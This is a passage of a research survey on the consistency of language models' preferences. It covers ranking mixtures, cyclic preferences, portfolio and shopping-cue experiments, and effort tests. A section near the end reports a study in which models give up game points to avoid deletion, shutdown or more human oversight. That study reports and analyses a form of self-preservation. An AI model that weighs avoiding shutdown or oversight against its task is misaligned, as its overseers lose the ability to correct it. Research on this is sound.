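Here π*ₖ* is how often the language model uses ranking *k*, θ*ₖ* gives the scores in that ranking, and α*ₖ* is the chance that it picks at random instead. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 2 if a model uses two rankings equally often and about 1.4 if it uses one of them 90% of the time. An asterisk marks a fit that the researchers flagged as unreliable.

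| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

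To test whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with or without random picks. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for cities and jokes. This casts doubt on some of the counts in the table, such as the nearly five rankings for OLMo 3 on cities. A value close to the maximum of five may mean only that a few rankings did not fit the answers well. In tests on artificial data, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five.

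Some of the rankings make sense. When the researchers applied the method to people's answers to the car dilemmas, the largest component (59% of the weight) prioritized children and pregnant women, and another (26%) prioritized doctors and executives. Gemma 4's only ranking resembled the largest human component, with a correlation of 0.68. For city populations, the components seem to reflect confusion about particular places. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1's components ranked it third and its main one ranked it 41st.

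Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these components, and that errors correlated across items could produce the same pattern. A more basic limit is that each sample contains only one choice, so the data can't show whether a model that follows one ranking when it compares Denver with Detroit would follow the same ranking on another pair. The fit also pools eight combinations of wording and order, so some components could reflect the wording. Researchers could test for separate rankings directly by asking a model many times for a complete ranking in one answer and checking whether the rankings fall into a few groups.

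The moral study gives another reason for doubt. The mixture of Bradley–Terry models is a random utility model, and only 13 of the 60 moral data sets, all of which kept the order fixed, fitted any random utility model. Pooling can only make a mixture fit better, so the mixture should fit best on pooled answers like those Chawla and colleagues used. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and the moral study's strict test rejects even a very small misfit.

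### Must a language model have cyclic preferences?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that if a language model spreads its probability over several rankings, its preferences are bound to be intransitive. A language model's answer depends on how likely it calculates each possible next word to be, whereas an agent would choose the option with the highest expected value.

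The argument makes two assumptions about an ideally rational model. One is semantic coherence, which means that the probabilities of its answers to different prompts must fit together according to what the prompts mean. For example, it should be as likely to say "yes" when asked if a claim is true as to say "no" when asked if the claim is false. For choices, this means that all its answers come from one set of probabilities over rankings. The other assumption is that the model remains uncertain about which ranking to follow. Goldstein gives these probabilities as an example:

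| Ranking | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A over B over C | 40% |
| B over C over A | 20% |
| C over A over B | 20% |
| C over B over A | 20% |

The rankings that place A over B have a total probability of 60%, as do those that place B over C and those that place C over A. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. This cycle leaves it open to a money pump.

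However, uncertainty alone does not guarantee a cycle. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the most likely answers all follow it. If every way of dividing the probability among the six rankings of three options is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 16. A cycle somewhere among the options becomes more likely as their number grows, but it is never certain.

Goldstein adds that a model that samples its answers can be money-pumped if it gives some probability to each of two rankings, because it may use one ranking for some pairs and the other for the rest. Two rankings do not always produce a cycle, however. If they are A over B over C and A over C over B, the model always puts A first, so its choices are transitive whichever ranking it uses for each pair. It could still lose money by paying to swap B for C and later paying to swap back.

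The data from Wasson and colleagues allow a direct test of the argument, because a model that meets the semantic coherence assumption must pass their mixture test. Thirteen data sets passed, and in all 13 the most likely answers formed a ranking instead of the predicted cycle. Of the 47 that failed, 23 fitted a single ranking and 24 contained a cycle. The cycles therefore appeared only in data sets where the choice probabilities were inconsistent with each other, which the order effects may partly explain.

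Goldstein recognises that a model could avoid cycles by giving up semantic coherence. It could answer two of the three pairs as usual and then make its answer on the third agree with them. He expects this to make the model worse at predicting text. He also doubts that more training would make a model certain enough to escape the problem, because training penalises extreme predictions. But Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more confident, and GPT-5.2 followed one ranking at least 90% of the time in half of its moral data sets. Developers also train chat models with rewards, so a model's answers need not be as varied as the text it learned from. Goldstein treats that training as irrelevant to the argument, but it could change the uncertainty the argument depends on.

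He also limits the argument to questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model has its earlier choices of A over B and B over C in context, and can then choose A over C to be consistent, like the resolute agent that sticks to its plan. To exploit the model's cyclic preferences, a seller would have to make each offer in a new conversation, to copies of the model that draw on the same money but have no record of one another's trades.

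## Whether a language model's preferences carry over to other menus, contexts and tasks

Most of the tests in the previous section asked a language model to choose between two options without any background. Predicting behaviour from the fitted utilities requires them to hold also when a third option is added, when the question comes with background, and when the model is given a task that doesn't involve choosing between options.

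### Adding a worse portfolio

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation, which measures risk, between 10% and 55%. For the seven models with openly available weights, they read the scores the model assigned to each possible next token. For the other five, they estimated the probability of each answer, mostly by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

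A language model converts its scores into probabilities using a formula with the same form as Luce's. At the standard setting, the probability of the letter A is e^(score of A) divided by the sum of e^(score) over every token the model could produce. The constant-ratio rule therefore holds automatically within one prompt. But adding a third portfolio means writing a new prompt, which can change every score, so a test of the rule must compare the ratio of A's probability to B's across prompts.

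The third portfolio, C, had a lower expected return and a higher risk than both A and B. The decoys in the animal experiments were often worse than only one of the original options. This test is more lenient, because C gives no obvious reason to favour either A or B. If *D* is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds of A over B when C is added, the index for IIA is

2 ÷ (1 + e^|*D*|).

Suppose a model chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% when they are the only options, so the odds of A over B are 1.5 to 1. If adding C triples the odds to 4.5 to 1, the index is 2 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.5. The index is also 0.5 if the odds instead fall to a third of their original value, and it is 1 if they stay the same.

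The last column of the table gives the factor by which the odds typically changed, calculated from the index. This factor is rough because the index is an average over many menus.

| Model | Transitivity | IIA index | Change in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 times |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.4 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 times |
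| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6 times |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 2.4 times |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.0 times |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5.1 times |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2 times |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15 times |

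The transitivity score measures how often a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Random answers would score 0.5. All the models except Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 0.957 and 1.000. The test was fairly easy, because in a third of the pairs one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, and no model got such a pair wrong. Portfolios are also easier to rank than moral wrongs, because two numbers describe a portfolio completely.

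The changes in odds probably break regularity as well. The models should rarely choose C, since they strongly favour a portfolio that is better in both respects. If C takes 1% of the choices in the example above, A's share rises from 60% to 81%. When a model already has a strong preference, though, even a large change in odds has little effect on its choices. If the odds in favour of A are 999 to 1, a fifteenfold fall still leaves A with 98.5% of the choices. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this matters mainly when the model is close to indifferent.

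The index can also make a decisive model look less consistent than it is. If one model's scores are all twice as large as another's, the same change in how it values the portfolios produces twice the change in log-odds. Gemma 4 has the lowest index, but its scores respond almost 40 times as strongly to return as those of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the highest. The third portfolio had about the same effect on Gemma as 2 percentage points of extra return on one of the original two, compared with 4 or 5 points for Llama, so Gemma is more consistent by this measure.

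### Identical options and new wording

IIA was the weakest axiom in the study, according to its authors, but by their own scores 11 of the 12 models did worse than on IIA when both options were the same portfolio. GPT-4o, for example, put nearly all its probability on one of the two letters labelling the options. Buchanan and Foster regard this as harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

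Position does affect choices between portfolios that differ. When neither portfolio was better in both respects, the open-weight models in 14% of cases picked the same slot before and after the experimenters swapped the two. This rose to 42% when the portfolios had about the same fitted utility. The models with the strongest position bias also tended to have low IIA scores, so the two problems may be related. The experimenters corrected for position before they calculated the index, but a menu of three also has an extra line of text and a third letter. Adding a line that describes no option would show how much of the shift comes from the longer prompt alone.

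Rewording the question changed some models' attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility equal to expected return minus β times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, where a larger β means more risk aversion. For Gemma 4, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when the same figures appeared in a compact list. But Llama's choices respond so weakly to the figures that it has little attitude to risk to carry over from one wording to another.

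Training can make a model more consistent across menus, but only if the developer aims for it. The experimenters trained Llama 3.1 8B to be almost neutral towards risk. When they trained it mainly to match a utility function on pairs of portfolios, it did so almost perfectly but still violated IIA, with an index of only 0.36. A second version, which was also penalised for faults such as letting a worse third portfolio change the odds between the other two, reached 0.95. The two versions also differed in other training settings, so the penalties may not explain the whole gain.

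### When the question comes with a story

Real requests usually include some background. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products such as jam or a chef's knife. They put either a neutral statement of need or one of five pairs of cues before each question. The cues come from research showing that shoppers pay more attention to quality when they buy for pleasure and to price when they buy for a practical purpose.

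| Type of cue | Pleasure | Practical purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for shopping | curiosity, or a possible upgrade | routine replacement |
| Shop | specialist page with staff picks | comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | gift card or credit | bank account |
| Justification | a treat after a small reward | an ordinary purchase |
| Way of thinking | how the product would improve the experience | how to get the purchase done |

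All 12 models chose the premium version more often after the pleasure cues than after the practical ones, on average more than twice as often. The justification cue had the largest effect, a 248% increase, which would take a model from 20% premium choices to 70%. The payment cue had the smallest, a 36% increase. Without a cue, the models' choices were much closer to those they made after the pleasure cues, so most of the gap comes from the practical cues reducing premium choices.

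This is not necessarily inconsistent. A shopper who mentions a treat is telling the assistant something about what they want, and a good assistant should use that information. By the same reasoning that showed the foraging animals' choices could be consistent, "premium jam as a treat" and "premium jam as a routine replacement" are different options. The payment cue is the hardest to justify this way. The shopper keeps any unspent balance in both cases, so a dollar saved is worth about the same, apart from the limits on where a gift card can be spent. The models still responded to the payment cue, though less than to the others.

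Cues moved choice percentages most when a model was undecided without them, and Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in the models' underlying scores. A fixed bonus for the premium option would not explain both results, because it would move percentages most near 50% but shift every score by the same amount.

They also tested a theory of human choice by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, in which people first decide what kind of purchase they are making and then pay more attention to either price or quality. The theory predicts that a pleasure cue makes the chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, close to the 25% expected if each sensitivity had moved up or down at random. The opposite pattern appeared in only 12%, so the theory may be partly true of these models, but it doesn't reliably predict the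 effect of a particular cue.

Earlier questions in a conversation also affect a model's choices. The experimenters put eight other shopping questions, without answers, before a neutral test question. Models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight had practical cues and 74% of the time when all eight had pleasure cues. A utility function fitted to separate conversations may therefore predict choices poorly in the middle of a long one.

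### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Another way to test whether preferences generalise is to improve one option and see whether the model prefers it more strongly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A language model wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and a second model tried to recover the intended order as a check. After this screening, 100 of the 146 ladders remained.

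The experimenters compared every rung with the same 30 outside statements, ten times in each order. For each model and outside statement, the rungs' win rates form a seven-point curve, which passes if it never falls from one rung to the next. On average, 59.5% of the curves passed, ranging from 10% to 80% across models. When the models compared two rungs directly, they chose the higher one about 97% of the time, so the failures do not come from misunderstanding the ladders.

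Some of these failures are violations of transitivity. If a model prefers rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to an outside statement, and that statement to rung 5, it has a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the claim that language models have coherent values, but the figures conflict less with the low cycle rates in earlier work than they seem to. Seven rungs form 21 pairs, and a single reversed pair fails the whole curve. If every failing curve had just one reversed pair, only about 2% of pairs would be in the wrong order. A curve also fails if the rate at which the model prefers a rung to the outside statement drops from 95% to 90% at the next rung, but this doesn't create a cycle, because the model still prefers both rungs to the statement.

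A flat curve also passes, because it never falls. For example, a model that rejects all seven rungs in favour of the outside statement has a flat curve at zero. Those choices are coherent if the outside statement is much better than anything on the ladder, but they give little evidence about whether the model values the higher rungs more. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its average curve was notably flat. A model that picked an answer at random for each question and then stuck to it would pass only about 3% of the time.

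### Whether written reasoning helps

Ajayi and colleagues ran six models with and without written reasoning and concluded that reasoning matters more for coherence than model size. The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell and the percentage with a statistically clear upward trend.

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Clear rise, without reasoning | Clear rise, with reasoning |
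| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

The large gains all come from one family of models. Reasoning helped Opus and Nemotron only slightly and made GLM-4.5 worse. In all six models, reasoning reduced the number of curves that clearly rose, which suggests that more became flat. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models giving the same answer on every rung after reasoning.

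Sun and colleagues, however, found that turning on reasoning in four Qwen 3 models did not shrink the effect of the shopping cues, and in two of them the effect grew significantly. Reasoning made all four models respond to the cue about ways of thinking as Bordalo's theory predicts, with less attention to price and more to quality, but this cue is close to an instruction on how to think. Reasoning had inconsistent effects with the other cues.

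These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. On the ladders, the model has to notice that one outcome is a better version of another and prefer it, and writing out the comparison should help with that. In the shopping questions, the cue is the only background the model has, so a model that looks for reasons will find one in the cue. Also, no model was tested with and without reasoning in both experiments. A fair comparison would test the same models on ladders and cues together, with and without reasoning.

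Buchanan and Foster's main results come from single-letter answers without written reasoning. When they let four small models write out their reasoning before answering, the position bias grew in all four, and in one it switched to favour the other position. For two equally good portfolios, the fitted bias of Llama 3.1 8B implies odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of the first without reasoning and 14 to 1 with it. Reasoning also made most of these models more responsive to risk and return, but the bias grew faster. This is hard to reconcile with the higher scores that Tak and colleagues found for models that reason about gambles. One possible explanation is that models of 8 or 9 billion parameters are too weak to use the reasoning well, and settle on the first option before they justify it.

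In both 2026 studies, larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more of the ladder tests than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. The two larger Qwen 3 models responded less to shopping cues than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model responded about three times as much as the smallest. The improvement with scale that Mazeika and colleagues found may apply to cycles among random outcomes but not to cues or graded outcomes. Developers also often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes size a less reliable measure of ability.

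### Working for a preferred outcome

A preference that shows up only in multiple-choice questions matters much less than one that guides what a system does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred.

They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas. Three concerned lives saved, such as 1,000 people of a given nationality or 60 giant pandas, and the fourth concerned government policies. They fitted a separate utility function for each model in each area. The utilities predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit with a mean accuracy of 0.944. This may partly be because a model that always prefers to save more lives is easy to predict. But accuracy was 0.921 for policies, which don't state a number of lives.

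Next, each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then judged which of the two entries was better, without seeing the promise.

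| Comparison | Win rate of the first | Clear improvements, out of 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The 28 cases are the seven models on each of four tasks. The confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the experiment rules out all but a small average effect. A bigger gap in utility between the two outcomes made no detectable difference, and neither did written reasoning, which the experimenters tried on the essays.

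An agent that always does its best would also produce equally good work for both outcomes, whatever it preferred. But these models were not doing their best, since an instruction to try hard improved the results. The instruction may not have worked by increasing effort, though. It also made the essays and reports longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer ones, so it may only have specified what sort of text to write. If so, the models may have no general level of effort for an incentive to raise.

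A consequence mentioned in the prompt can still affect the quality of the work. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause. This looks like a trained response to harmful requests, because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject.

They conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that a preference will motivate behaviour elsewhere. This holds for the quality of a piece of writing, but preferences may matter more when the action is itself a choice. They cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation recommendations and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An agent's decision about which supplier to pay or which file to delete is also a choice, so a fitted utility function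 might well predict it.

### Giving up points to avoid deletion

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested how models trade off points in a game against their own treatment. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with the goal of getting as many as possible. But picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, more human oversight or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 brings free time instead. Each model played 50 times at each level.

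An agent that weighs points against a penalty should pick 3 when the penalty is mild and switch to 2 when it is severe. Mikaelson and colleagues looked for this switch by fitting a curve to the probability of picking 3. If the log-odds are 4 minus 0.8 times the severity, for example, the model has a 50% chance of picking 3 at a severity of 5. They tested eight models on six kinds of consequence, for 48 combinations. Severity had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 combinations, but only five met their standard for a coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

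The last figure is weak evidence against coherent preferences. A model that ranks options only by points will pick 3 at every level, and one that always avoids any risk of deletion will pick 2 at every level above zero. Both rankings are consistent, although neither model makes a trade-off. The first model is also following the prompt's instructions. At severity 0, picking 3 has no penalty, so a model that still avoids it is probably reacting to the word "deletion" rather than to the consequence. The unstable switching that the study reports in 45.8% of combinations is better evidence of inconsistency, since a fixed trade-off should produce at most one switch.

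### Are the inconsistencies systematic?

An analyst can correct a bias that always points the same way, but erratic choices are hard to predict however much data one has. Position bias is mostly consistent, since averaging over both orders removes much of it. The shopping cues also moved every model's choices in the same direction, but their effects on price and quality sensitivity varied so much between models and cues that a result for one model is of little use in predicting another's.

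Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures on their ladders are systematic because they cluster by topic. Without reasoning, 68% of curves passed for statements about life and species, against 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. They suggest that the training text contains more disagreement about the last two, and that random noise would have spread the failures evenly. However, life and species has only four ladders, religion one and personal freedom three, so a few badly written statements could produce the gap. Random noise would also not spread the failures evenly, because it reverses more choices where the rungs are close in value.

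Noise in a language model also differs from noise in a bee. An open-weight model gives the same scores every time it gets the same prompt, and randomness enters only when the software samples a token from them. Ajayi and colleagues turned sampling off, and the reversals remained. Such a reversal may follow no pattern that an analyst can find but still recur whenever someone asks the same question. A bee's lapse on one flower is gone by the next visit, whereas a seller who stumbled on a model's reversal could use it repeatedly.

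### Four ways to predict a model's choices

Suppose an analyst has thousands of a model's pairwise choices and wants to predict what the model will do next. At least four accounts of its preferences could fit the data. The table compares their predictions for a choice between A and B, with any position bias averaged out.

| Account | If a clearly worse option is added | If A improves slightly | Evidence against it |
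| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One utility function with noise | neither A nor B gains share | A's share rises a little | a reliable cycle |
| Mixture of rankings | neither A nor B gains share | A's share rises or stays the same | A or B gains share |
| Values that depend on the menu | A or B may gain, according to a stated rule | depends on the rule | a shift that breaks the rule |
| Incomplete preferences | A's share may change if the two are incomparable | no change until the improvement is large | odds that move with every small improvement |

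The single utility function is the natural model to start with, because it needs only one number per option and predicted more than nine in ten of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman held back from fitting. But those choices involved the same lists of outcomes and the same kind of question as the choices used to fit it, which made them the easiest kind to predict. In its simplest form, the model also implies the constant-ratio rule, which the portfolio choices violated.

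A mixture of rankings can also account for cycles, but it needs more data because each ranking has its own set of scores. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking, but it failed on most of Wasson and colleagues' moral data sets. If adding an option raises another option's share of choices, that is evidence against both a mixture and a single utility function. The portfolio experiment probably contains many such cases.

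Values that depend on the menu can explain those cases but, as with the foraging animals, they can explain any other case too unless a rule fixes the values in advance. Bordalo's theory provides such a rule for shopping cues. It correctly predicted the direction of the choices, but usually failed to predict the changes in price and quality sensitivity behind them. For portfolios, no rule yet predicts which way a worse third option will shift the odds.

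Incomplete preferences are the hardest to detect, because a model that finds two options incomparable still has to answer, and may take the first. For portfolios, the evidence is against incomparability. As one portfolio gradually improved, the odds shifted smoothly from favouring the other to favouring it, without a wide range in which improvements made no difference. Incomparability is more plausible between outcomes like a religious freedom and a rise in wages. The ladders could test for it as the extra dollar did with the Fabergé egg, by moving up one rung wherever a model is evenly split between a rung and an outside statement.

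Researchers have mostly tested these accounts on different data. A better test would fit all four to one model's choices from pairs, fix their predictions, and then score them on menus of three, questions with cues, and decisions the model makes during a longer task. The test should include a simple baseline, such as "choose the first option unless the other is clearly better", because position alone decided about two in five choices between nearly equal portfolios. It should also include tasks like essay writing, where the fitted utilities have so far predicted nothing.
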